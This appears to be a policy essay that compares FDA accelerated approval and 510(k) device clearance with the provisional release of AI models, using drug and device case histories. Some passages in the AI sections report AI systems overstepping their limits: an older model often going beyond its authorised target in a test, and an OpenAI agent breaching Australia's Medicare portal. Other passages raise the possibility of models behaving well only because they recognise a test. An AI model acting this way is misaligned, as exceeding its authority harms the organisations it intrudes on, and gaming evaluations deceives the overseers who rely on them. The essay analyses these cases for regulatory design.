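Biogen set the price of aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for drugs of this kind only for patients in studies that gathered more evidence, and few people ever received the drug.

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated and reported in 2022 that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, and had not kept proper records of all their contacts. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the committees also raised the possibility that the agency had misused accelerated approval as a workaround for a drug without enough evidence for full approval.

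In January 2024, Biogen announced that it was giving up aducanumab and ending the confirmatory trial, whose results the FDA had not required until 2030. The company said it wanted to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy. The FDA had approved the drug on the condition that Biogen test whether it helps patients, and we will probably never find out.

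### Harm that appears after approval

The worst harms of Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, became clear only after approval. In June 2023, the FDA granted it accelerated approval for boys aged 4 and 5 who could still walk, because treated boys made a shortened form of the muscle protein they lacked. The confirmatory trial missed its main goal. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain.

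In June 2024, the FDA nevertheless converted the approval for patients who could walk and added those who could not, over the objections of several of its own review teams. The following year, two patients who could not walk died of acute liver failure. In November 2025, the FDA added a boxed warning and removed patients who could not walk from the approved use. Even if the protein measurement had predicted muscle strength perfectly, it would not have measured the risk to the liver.

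### What the bargain depends on

Karas, in *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, reports a comparison of the route to a social compromise, in which patients get promising drugs sooner and companies promise to finish the research. A small calculation shows when this is a good deal for patients. Let q be the probability that the surrogate is right about a drug, G the patient's gain if it is, and L the loss from side effects, which the patient suffers either way. Before confirmation, the drug is worth taking on average if

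qG > L, or q > L/G

Suppose the side effects are as bad as losing two months of life. A drug for a fatal cancer that adds 12 months when it works is then worth taking if q is above 17%. For a milder disease, where the drug adds the equivalent of three months, q has to be above 67%.

The gain is largest when the disease is severe and patients have few alternatives. A large effect on the surrogate may increase both G and q. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts, who saw a large effect as a sign that a drug would succeed. The interviewees thought success was unlikely when a company used accelerated approval to salvage a drug that had failed to earn full approval.

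The FDA hasn't always insisted on a large effect. Exondys 51, an earlier drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was meant to restore the missing protein. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level before a benefit was reasonably likely. The agency approved the drug even though patients in the trials reached less than 1%.

Accelerated approval also depends on a confirmatory trial that someone can finish. If 10,000 people a year take a drug that doesn't work, a three-year trial limits the mistake to about 30,000 patients, but without a result that number keeps growing.

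### Does an AI release meet these conditions?

A typical release of a frontier model meets few of them. Most people who use a new model don't have a grave problem that only this model can solve, and they can usually keep using the previous one. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers lost only its improvements over GPT-6 Astra, which is much less than a dying patient loses when the FDA refuses the only promising drug. Some uses, such as medical research or fixing security flaws before attackers find them, have a stronger case for early access, but a general release also gives the model to everyone else.

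Developers can sometimes report a large effect on the surrogate. In the OpenAI test, for example, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas an older model, run without its usual safeguards, had often failed. A change that large would be encouraging in a drug trial, but a model, unlike a tumour, might behave well only because it recognises the test.

The FDA's position is that a company shouldn't use accelerated approval when no confirmatory study is possible. For AI models, such a study is feasible for everyday misbehaviour but not for a catastrophe. A developer could reasonably promise to confirm after release that its model rarely misreports its own work, but it couldn't make the same promise about biological weapons.

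### Benefit to the patient, harm to others

A deeper difference is that a drug surrogate is a proxy for a benefit to the person who takes the drug, whereas an AI safety evaluation is a proxy for the absence of harm, and that harm often falls on people other than the user.

Accelerated approval relaxes only the requirements for evidence of benefit. The law still holds the drug to the same safety standard as any other, although the FDA admits that smaller and shorter trials will miss more of the rare and delayed harms. It is therefore a precedent for acting on an unvalidated measure of a product's benefit. A government that let a company release a model because it passed an unvalidated safety test would be going further than the FDA does.

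The difference also affects who can accept the risk. A patient with a fatal cancer can read the label, talk to a doctor and decide that a 20% chance of living longer is worth the side effects. If someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients never made that choice and may get nothing from the model. The inequality above doesn't apply to them, because they bear L while someone else receives G. A government can still add up everyone's gains and losses, but it is then deciding how much risk some people may impose on others, and no surrogate can determine that limit.

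AI models can help third parties too. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone who relies on that software is safer once the developers fix it. Holding the model back leaves them exposed, which is a good reason to count wrong holds. But this makes the model more like a vaccine than a cancer drug, since a vaccine also protects people who never took it. Regulators usually want trials with thousands of volunteers before approving a vaccine, because it goes to healthy people, and the benefit to others hasn't led them to accept thin evidence of safety.

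Another part of the 1992 rule fits this problem better. It lets the FDA approve an effective drug that is safe only under restrictions, by limiting it to certain facilities or to doctors with special training. The FDA can withdraw the drug if the restrictions don't work. A developer could similarly limit a model that is good at finding security flaws to organisations that maintain important software. The developer would still need evidence that those organisations can keep the model from being stolen or misused, but that is easier to check than how the public would use it.

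## Checking and reversing a provisional approval

An accelerated approval is provisional only if the company finishes its confirmatory trial and the FDA can act on a bad result. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that 104 of the 278 approvals since 1992 still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those 104 had missed at least one original completion date. Four of the 35 were between five and nearly 12 years late. Over four years, the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with late trials.

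The count of 35 in 104 probably understates the problem. A quarter of all accelerated approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, so many of the unfinished trials weren't due yet, and the count leaves out trials that finished late. In a study reported by HCPLive, 54 of about 100 trials that had finished or fallen due by September 2021 were late. Half of the late trials had finished by then, typically a year after the deadline. Companies missed the deadline in 93% of the trials for diseases other than cancer, compared with 46% of the cancer trials.

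### Why the trial slips

The inspector general thought companies "may have little incentive to complete trials promptly" once they could sell the drug, as Craven (2022), in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*, reported. A rough calculation shows why. Let f be the chance that the trial will fail, R the drug's yearly earnings, and G the extra yearly earnings that full approval would bring. If the company puts off the result for a year, it gains fR on average, because a drug that was going to fail stays on sale for another year. It loses (1 − f)G. Delay therefore pays if

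fR > (1 − f)G

Suppose the drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing. Delay pays unless full approval would add more than $133 million a year. If the chance of failure is 70%, full approval would have to add more than $467 million. The companies with the weakest drugs gain the most from waiting, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that late trials tend to involve drugs that had small benefits and safety concerns at the time of approval. These trials may also be late because a drug with a small effect needs a larger trial, which takes longer.

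Patients also have little reason to join a confirmatory trial. Folotyn, a drug for a rare lymphoma, received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors began to use it as standard treatment, which made it increasingly hard to find patients for a trial. The company hadn't settled on a dose for combining Folotyn with other drugs, and in 2019 it sold the drug to another manufacturer. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

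If a trial fails, the FDA has to take a drug away from people who may believe it is helping them. In April 2021, its advisers reviewed six cancer approvals and recommended withdrawing only two. After the deaths of patients on Elevidys, the muscular dystrophy treatment, the FDA skipped its usual withdrawal procedure and demanded that the company stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA again allowed treatment for patients who could still walk.

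### Two withdrawals that companies fought

In February 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Genentech's bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer. According to The ASCO Post, adding it to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel had lengthened progression-free survival by 5.5 months in a trial called E2100. The FDA reported smaller gains in two later trials that combined it with other chemotherapy, such as 2.9 months in one part of the RIBBON1 trial, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe the later trials as showing no gain. The FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin* also says that the drug did not help women live longer and increased serious side effects.

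The FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 against Avastin's breast cancer approval in July 2010, and the agency proposed withdrawing it late that year. Genentech asked for a hearing, which ended in a 6 to 0 vote for withdrawal in June 2011, R&D World reported. The panel also advised against leaving the approval in place while Genentech ran more studies, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval in November 2011.

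Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed thought accelerated approval had worked as it should in this case. Hamburg still had to judge whether a shorter delay in tumour growth was worth the side effects, because the later trials had confirmed part of the effect on the surrogate. Her decision was easier to carry out than most because the drug stayed on sale for other cancers and doctors could still prescribe it.

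Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a single trial of 463 women, using the length of the pregnancy as a proxy for the baby's health. The trial's planners had expected 37% of untreated women to give birth before 37 weeks, but 55% of the placebo group did. In the Makena group, about 37% did, which is the rate the planners had expected without treatment.

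The confirmatory trial began in 2009, before the approval. Once Makena was on sale, recruitment in the United States became increasingly difficult. Russia and Ukraine supplied 61% of the 1,708 women. The trial finished in 2018, and the FDA's figures show how little of the first result was left:

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks, first trial | 37% | 55% |
| Birth before 37 weeks, confirmatory trial | 23% | 22% |
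| Birth before 35 weeks, confirmatory trial | 11% | 12% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication, confirmatory trial | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Better validation of the surrogate would not have prevented this mistake, because the drug's effect on the surrogate itself did not replicate. Only a second trial could reveal that.

The company announced the trial result in March 2019. In October the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, but the agency took another year to propose withdrawal. According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), the company asked for a hearing within days, the FDA took ten months to grant it, and the two sides then spent 14 months on preparations, including disputes over documents. At the hearing in October 2022, the panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market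 during a new trial. The FDA withdrew it on 6 April 2023. Fortune (2023) called this the first time the agency had forced out a drug approved on promising early data. In the bevacizumab case, the agency had removed only one of the drug's uses.

Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued plausibly that the drug might still help high-risk women, because women in the second trial were at much lower risk than those in the first. FDA staff looked for a larger effect in high-risk women and found no sign of one in either trial. The second trial's confidence interval was also discouraging, since it included a fall of at most 3 percentage points in births before 37 weeks, compared with the 18-point fall in the first trial. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician on the panel, pointed out that this didn't prove the drug useless and that "we just don't know".

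Covis wanted to keep selling Makena to high-risk women while it ran another trial. The FDA expected that trial to take about ten years and thought Covis couldn't recruit American women for it while they could get the drug outside the trial. The panel's patient representative agreed that she would find a way to get Makena if it were on sale. Another member feared that withdrawal would discourage women from joining a trial.

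### The 2022 reform and its results

Congress responded to cases like these in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA require that a trial be under way before approval. The Act also requires progress reports every 180 days instead of once a year and gives the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure, which it can use even when a company just fails to pursue its trial diligently. None of these changes applied to Makena, because the FDA had already published its proposal to withdraw the drug.

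To keep "under way" from becoming a formality, the FDA says in its draft guidance that the company should propose benchmarks the agency can check on the day of approval, such as the number of hospitals taking part and the pace of recruitment. Patients in a preliminary dose-finding phase don't count. If the company misses a benchmark, the FDA will consider why, and how the company plans to catch up, before deciding whether to approve the drug.

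A company can also use early surrogate results from a trial to support accelerated approval, then keep the same patients in the trial until the clinical outcome is known. This avoids recruiting a second group, although some patients may leave once they can get the drug from their doctor. Makena's trial had been running for over a year at approval and took another seven years to finish, so for a drug that people badly want, a fully enrolled trial is a much better safeguard than one that has only started.

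The rule also works only if the company can pay for a trial before it has anything to sell. In September 2025 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Forzinity, a drug for a genetic disorder that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. On approval, the manufacturer would receive a voucher for faster review of another drug, and it had planned to fund the confirmatory trial by selling the voucher. The manufacturer didn't have to start enrolling patients in the trial until early 2026.

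Withdrawals have become much more common, but FDORA didn't cause most of them. As of May 2026, the FDA's *Withdrawn* list had 31 cancer uses. Of these, 25 had been withdrawn since the start of 2020, 16 of them before FDORA became law. The FDA's cancer centre had started a programme in 2021 to monitor accelerated approvals, and companies mostly withdrew when the agency asked. The nine uses withdrawn after FDORA had been on the market for a median of three years, though one use of the lymphoma drug Imbruvica had lasted nine and a half. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) counts nine withdrawn drugs for other diseases. A higher count may mean that the FDA corrects mistakes sooner, or that it has made more of them.

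Companies have contested only three withdrawals, and just one of these came under the new procedure:

| Drug | Accelerated approval | Proposal to withdraw | Withdrawal | Months from proposal to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | February 2008 | Late 2010 | November 2011 | 11 |
| Makena | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 |
| Pepaxto (multiple myeloma) | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 |

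The FDA can still hesitate before proposing to withdraw an approval. In 2024 it refused to convert its provisional approval of Ocaliva, a liver drug, to full approval after the trials failed to show a benefit and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. But it left the drug on the market until 2025, when it found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer to withdraw it.

Hayes reports that more than a quarter of patients with certain cancers received one of three drugs instead of standard care before the drugs' approvals were withdrawn. But Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research in which doctors prescribed such drugs less after a negative trial, although the drugs were still on sale for other uses. A regulator that publishes results quickly can therefore prevent some of the harm while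 a withdrawal is still being disputed.

### What a reversible decision needs

The cost of a wrong approval is roughly

loss = h × (t + w) + r

Here h is the harm per month while people use the product, t is the number of months until someone discovers the mistake, w is the number of months it then takes to remove the product, and r is the harm that continues after removal. For Makena, t was 97 months and w was 49. Even if the FDA had withdrawn the drug on the day the result came out, it would have been on sale for eight years.

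To keep t short, a regulator needs a named outcome, a deadline, and someone who must pay for the study. It also needs incident reports, which can reveal harms the study wasn't designed to find, such as the liver failures after Elevidys. Authority to reverse the decision shortens w. Keeping r small requires a product that can be recalled. Even with Makena, the FDA acknowledged that distributors and patients already had some supplies.

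For an AI model, the outcome could be how often agents exceed their instructions in real use, with a forecast based on the developer's evaluations. The developer would have to name this outcome before release. Otherwise, the developer could choose whichever measure had improved, much as cancer drug companies have often used one surrogate measure to confirm another.

Deadlines are harder to set for AI models because developers replace them so quickly. If a company releases a new model every three months and each confirmatory study takes nine, the result for one model arrives just as its third successor comes out, and the public is always using an unconfirmed model. Biogen escaped its obligation to test aducanumab by giving up the drug, and an AI company could escape a similar obligation every few months by replacing its model, without losing customers. A regulator could respond by making the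 developer responsible for finishing the study even after it releases a successor, and by keeping the successor provisional until the result is in.

For common misbehaviour, the study can be short. If a misbehaviour happens once in 100,000 conversations, 10 million conversations will contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A popular service could collect that many conversations in days. Developers can also avoid the recruitment problem that hurt Makena's trial, because they control who gets the new model. They can keep some randomly chosen users on the old model, as in the audit experiments that Schultzberg proposed. They have to start before general release, because afterwards they will have no comparison group.

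The developer is the obvious one to pay, as it has the money and the usage records. But the inequality for drug companies applies to it too. If a provisional release already reaches every customer, full approval adds nothing, so G is zero and the developer gains by never finishing the study. A regulator could change this by limiting a provisional release to some customers or uses, so that a good result opens up a larger market. It could also require the developer to set the money aside before release. Neither idea helps much with a model that a developer gives away and thousands of other people modify, because it isn't clear who should pay or what they should study.

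### An incident that took three months to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

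Both judgements make sense. A breach that does little damage can still be strong evidence about what an agent may do next time, so a rule that requires reports only of serious damage would miss some of the most useful cases. Until the government knew about the breach, it couldn't check its other systems for similar intrusions or ask for limits on the agent. OpenAI has recently gone about three months between releases, so a report that late may concern a model it has already replaced.

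Progress reports every 180 days would not solve this, because they could arrive even later. Drug companies have a separate duty to report a side effect that is both serious and unexpected to the FDA within 15 days of learning of it. An AI developer under a similar deadline would also need a duty to look for incidents, or it could comply by not noticing them. Doctors and patients can report a drug's side effects themselves, but the victim of an intrusion may never find out that an AI agent was responsible, because often only the developer's records can show it. The developer should report to the victim as well as the regulator, so that the victim can secure its systems.

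### Which models can be withdrawn

Even the seven months it took to withdraw Pepaxto's approval could be longer than an AI model stays on the market. A regulator would need the power to suspend a model first and hear the developer's objections afterwards, within days or weeks. The Elevidys dispute shows the risk of doing this without a settled procedure. A mistaken suspension would be a wrong hold and could disrupt many businesses at once. If only the developer can suspend a model, the decision is left to the party that earns money while the model stays available.

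A developer can easily remove a model that runs only on servers it controls. It can switch the model off for everyone at once, which a drug company can't do with pills patients already have at home, and return users to the previous version. Anthropic's Claude Fable was shut down and brought back in 2026. But switching off a model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as copying private data or explaining to someone how to carry out an attack.

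A developer gives up this control if it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work). Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can take down its own copy but not the others, so w in the formula has no upper limit. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a hosted model, so reversing a provisional release also depends on the developer's security.

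Publishing weights is therefore permanent, and accelerated approval is no precedent for doing it on evidence that the developer promises to supply later. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, finish the study there, and publish the weights only if the results are good. This would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copy, and the study would miss any misuse that becomes possible only after someone removes the safeguards. Evaluators would have to test for that before publication, on a version with the safeguards removed.

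## Clearing a medical device by comparison with an earlier one

Accelerated approval still requires a drug company to run trials of the drug itself, but manufacturers of medical devices often don't have to run trials of a new device. They can instead get it cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one, the *predicate device*. This route is called 510(k), after a section of American law. Shapiro (2014), who defends it in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, says that about 98% of the devices that need FDA review before sale go through it.

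### Five questions

The manufacturer chooses the predicate, and FDA reviewers work through a flowchart. The version in the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) comes down to five questions:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the predicate legally on the market? | Continue | Refuse |
| 2. Do both devices have the same intended use? | Continue | Refuse |
| 3. Do they have the same technology? | Clear | Continue |
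| 4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? | Refuse | Continue |
| 5. Do sound tests show that the new device is as safe and effective? | Clear | Refuse |

The first question excludes very few devices. A manufacturer can't cite a device that the FDA itself has taken off the market, or one that a court has found to be adulterated or wrongly labelled. But companies start most recalls themselves, so a recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate.

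A device's intended use is its general purpose, which is broader than the particular disease or patient it is for. A metal plate for fractures in the middle of a long bone has the same intended use as one for fractures at the ends. But if the FDA has cleared a surgical tool for destroying heart tissue and the manufacturer wants to sell it as a treatment for an irregular heartbeat, the FDA regards that as a new intended use. This is because doctors need to know whether patients get better, and the earlier clearance covered only whether the tool destroys tissue safely.

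The fourth question tests whether the predicate's record is relevant. In one of the FDA's examples, a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos is the predicate for one that uses a laser. The laser produces heat, and experience with the mechanical tool provides no information about what heat does to an embryo, so the FDA would reject the comparison. For a knee implant with a new coating, reviewers would ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone. They asked the same about the old coating, so the application can go on to the fifth question.

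To judge whether a new device is equivalent to an earlier one, the FDA starts with the least demanding evidence that might be enough. It looks first at descriptions of the device, then at laboratory tests of properties such as strength and wear, then at animal studies, and at tests on patients only if the other evidence isn't enough. In 2014, the office that handles most devices was asking for patient data in fewer than 10% of submissions. A 1997 law forbids the agency to ask for more than the minimum it needs to judge equivalence.

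A manufacturer refused for lack of data can apply again with better tests. If the device has a new use or raises new questions, the manufacturer normally has to seek *premarket approval*, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. New kinds of device that pose less risk can instead take a middle route called De Novo.

### A temporary measure that stayed

Before 1976, most medical devices reached American patients without any review. Congress then divided them into three classes by risk and required premarket approval for the highest. The FDA had to sort more than 1,700 types of device that were already on sale. Any new device would automatically fall into the highest class unless it was equivalent to one from before the law. Without that exception, a company with a slightly better wheelchair would have had to prove that it was safe and effective, while competitors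 could keep selling the old kind without proof.

Congress meant the 510(k) route to be a temporary measure while the FDA classified devices, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). A 1990 law let manufacturers also cite devices cleared since 1976, so each cleared device could support the clearance of the next.

The sorting also took much longer than planned. Congress had let some high-risk types of device from before 1976 use the 510(k) route until the FDA decided what to do with them, and Congress later set a deadline of 1996. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) found that the FDA still hadn't finished with 22 of 135 such types, including certain pacemakers and the balloon pumps that doctors place in the aorta to help a failing heart.

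The route saves a great deal of time and work. In 2006 the FDA spent an average of 54 days on a 510(k) submission and 283 on an application for premarket approval. From 2008 to 2017 it cleared about 2,825 devices a year and approved about 31 (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*). Requiring approval for every device would have meant about 90 times as many full reviews.

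The manufacturer saves even more, because it usually avoids a clinical trial. Skipping the trial makes sense for a device such as a blood pressure monitor with a new battery. A trial would delay the monitor by years, and doctors would learn almost nothing from it that they couldn't learn from laboratory tests, so requiring one would be a wrong hold.

### From a drug test to a cancer test

The trouble begins when manufacturers repeat the comparison. *Predicate creep* is the growth of a large difference from the original device through many small steps, each judged equivalent to the last. Hines and colleagues, who worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, traced one example through three products:

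| Cleared | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Remedi HS Drug Profiling System | Tests samples for illicit drugs |
| 2005 | BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software | Compares a patient's blood results with those of people who have autoimmune diseases |
| 2008 | Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test | Compares gene activity in a tumour with 15 common tumour types, to find where the cancer began |

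Each product was the predicate for the next. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, so in a sense they do the same thing. But a mistake by the tumour test could lead a doctor to choose the wrong chemotherapy, and we can't tell from the record of a drug test how often that would happen. Hines and colleagues don't show that the tumour test was inaccurate, but any evidence that it was accurate had to come from tests of the product itself, not from the chain of predicates.

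Creep can also happen when the purpose stays the same. Suppose that R is the complication rate of the original device, and that a comparison with the predicate would miss any increase smaller than a fraction e. After n generations, the complication rate could be as high as

R × (1 + e)^n

If the original rate is 10% and each comparison can miss a 5% relative increase, the rate could reach 14% after seven generations, even though every device passed. This is the worst case, because manufacturers also improve their products and some steps will lower the rate. Comparing the last device directly with the original would be much more likely to reveal the difference, but the 510(k) route doesn't require this.

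The formula has a second weakness. Even if e is zero, so that no device is worse than its predicate, we know only that the last device is as good as the first, and we don't know how good the first is unless someone measured R.

A device can also change a lot in one step by combining features from several predicates. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) found 50 devices from 15 FDA product categories in the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si. These devices included freezing probes, a hand-held retractor and an operating-table accessory. Surgeons knew many of these tools well, but that didn't mean they knew how a robot combining their functions would behave. Lefkovich and Rothenberg think laboratory testing deals with small changes effectively in most cases, but they are concerned about larger ones.

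Some manufacturers have used this route after a trial went badly. ReGen made a collagen implant, Menaflex, to replace damaged cartilage in the knee. The FDA first placed it in the highest risk class, and ReGen ran a two-year randomised trial, which showed no benefit on any of its three main measures. The FDA then let ReGen apply again on the grounds that the implant was equivalent to surgical mesh, which surgeons use in hernia repairs and other operations. An FDA reviewer objected that none of the meshes cited went into a weight-bearing joint.

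The FDA cleared Menaflex in December 2008 after refusing it twice. It later criticised its handling of the case, including giving in to pressure from the company and its allies in Congress. In 2010 it concluded that it should not have cleared the device. The case resembles that of aducanumab, where the agency also turned to indirect evidence after disappointing trials of the product itself.

### Seventy-seven meshes and their ancestors

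The most thorough study of a device family is Zargar and Carr (2018), *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*. They started with all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and traced each one's chain of predicates back as far as the public records went, finding 771 links among 477 devices.

A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes whose predicates were on record, 52 descended from meshes sold before 1976, and the others could not be traced past a missing document. Six of those early meshes were the ancestors of 97% of the predicates in the network. One of them, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

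Nobody had to show that the six original meshes were safe or effective, so R in the formula was never established. Later manufacturers didn't publicly provide the missing evidence. Zargar and Carr found no published clinical data for any of the eleven meshes that had more than 100 descendants each. For three of these, the FDA's public summaries mentioned laboratory tests with little or no detail. The manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than it published, but a surgeon choosing a mesh couldn't see it.

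Companies had recalled three of the ancestors for flaws in design or materials that caused serious harm. Twelve of the 74 recent meshes (16%) descended from at least one of these three. The recalls came three to five years after clearance, and manufacturers typically cite a predicate about four and a half years old. The FDA may therefore have cleared other devices with the same fault by the time someone discovers it.

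A device descended from a faulty one may not share its fault, because the manufacturer may have changed the part that failed. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) compared the wording of the FDA's device summaries. The descriptions of recalled insulin pumps were not very similar to those of pumps still on sale, which Pai took as a sign that the newer pumps might be safer. This is weak evidence, because two companies can describe the same faulty valve in different words. Finding out whether a fault has been passed on requires comparing the parts themselves.

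For years, the FDA let manufacturers sell one group of meshes based only on equivalence to earlier devices, but it eventually asked for direct evidence. Surgeons implanted these meshes through the vagina to support sagging pelvic organs, and women had reported serious complications. In 2014 the agency began moving the meshes into the highest risk class, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them because the companies had not shown that the meshes were safe and effective enough.

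### The metal hip

An artificial hip has a ball that turns in a socket. In DePuy's ASR XL, both parts were metal and shed metal particles as they rubbed together. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) identifies 95 different devices in the hip's ancestry. As Lefkovich and Rothenberg describe the paper's findings, the hip combined three features from separate predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison. The FDA cleared the combination without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled the hip in 2010.

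In the Australian registry of joint replacements, surgeons had to replace the ASR more often than other conventional hips after only nine months, and the gap widened with time. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, therefore thought that a trial might have caught the problem. That seems right for this hip, since a large enough trial could have detected the difference within a year or two. A trial of that length would miss the problem in an implant that starts to fail after ten years.

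The FDA later asked for more evidence. In May 2011 it ordered the manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) explains. Implants are very hard to recall, and for people who already had one, a bad result could mean another operation.

Under the FDA's 2014 guidance, a manufacturer can't take the intended use from one predicate device and the technology from another that has a different intended use. It can still combine features from several predicates that share an intended use, such as the tip of one dialysis catheter and the outer part of another. The safety of that combination depends on whether the parts affect each other, which is hard to learn from the records of devices that had only one of them.

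### Devices with recalled predicates

One faulty hip implant doesn't show that the whole clearance route is unsafe. In January 2023 *JAMA* published two studies that used the FDA's recall records to look for a general pattern.

Class I is the FDA's most serious category of recall, for faults that could well cause serious injury or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021, and identified the predicates of 127 of them. Of those 127 devices, 56 (44.1%) had at least one predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

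That percentage describes only devices that failed, so it can't show that recalled predicates are dangerous. The share could also be 44% among successful devices. The researchers therefore also followed devices cleared by citing a recalled predicate, and compared them with devices whose predicates were similar but had no such recall. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.40 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

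Even so, most devices with recalled predicates are never recalled for a serious fault. Dubin and colleagues put the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for cleared devices overall. Multiplying that by 6.4 gives about 6%, which suggests that more than nine in ten devices with recalled predicates would avoid such a recall. This estimate is rough because the two studies covered different devices.

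The other study, by Alexander Everhart and colleagues, covered many more devices and also counted less serious recalls. The researchers used software to extract the predicates from the documents for 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% of the devices had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. For each device, the researchers counted how many of its predicates had a recall still open when the device was cleared.

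Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than those whose predicates had none. MedTech Dive reported the increase as 81.2%, which is relative to the average risk of 11%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 15.8 points, because fewer than 1% of the devices had such predicates. Devices that cited more predicates or only recent ones were also recalled somewhat more often.

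The first team wanted stronger safeguards against bad predicates, while the second thought regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, a member of the second team, said in a university statement that the process "energizes innovation and competition" but could use more guidance on certain characteristics (Medical Xpress, *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, 2023).

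### What the recalls leave open

Neither study shows that citing a recalled predicate causes a later recall. An insulin pump can fail in more dangerous ways than a tongue depressor, so pumps will tend to have both recalled predicates and recalls of their own. The first study's matched comparison partly accounts for this, but it may not account for careless manufacturing at a factory that made both devices, or for inspectors who look harder at a device because its predicate failed.

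What the FDA should do depends on the cause. If the new device has inherited a bad design, refusing to accept the predicate would force the manufacturer to fix the design or supply better evidence. If all pumps of that kind are risky, the manufacturer could respond to a refusal by citing another pump and selling the same product.

Eric Henry, who advises manufacturers at the law firm King & Spalding, made a related objection in Schmitt (2023), *Expert*. A company may have to recall a good device because of a change it made years after clearance, or it may have made a recalled device safe again by the time someone cites it. He also pointed out that the FDA's definition of a recall includes corrections, such as repairs, that leave the device on the market. This is a good reason to concentrate on Class I recalls, as the first study did. Henry still advised companies to keep track of the predicates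 they had relied on.

Another reply is that cleared devices have a better record than fully approved ones. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices for between two and 12 years:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After adjusting for time on the market, the researchers found that approved devices were recalled at 2.74 times the rate of cleared ones. For Class I recalls, the ratio was 7.30. Earlier studies had found the opposite, mostly because they examined only recalled devices and did not account for the larger number of cleared devices.

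These figures don't mean that clearance is the safer procedure. Only high-risk devices normally need premarket approval, so the table largely compares devices such as pacemakers with lower-risk ones such as powered wheelchairs. The FDA also watches approved devices more closely, and it records later modifications of an approved device under the original approval, so a recall caused by a modification counts against the original. The table does show that most cleared devices are never recalled. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), Dhawan, Boric and colleagues report an even lower recall rate for that specialty, 6.2% of 3,194 devices.

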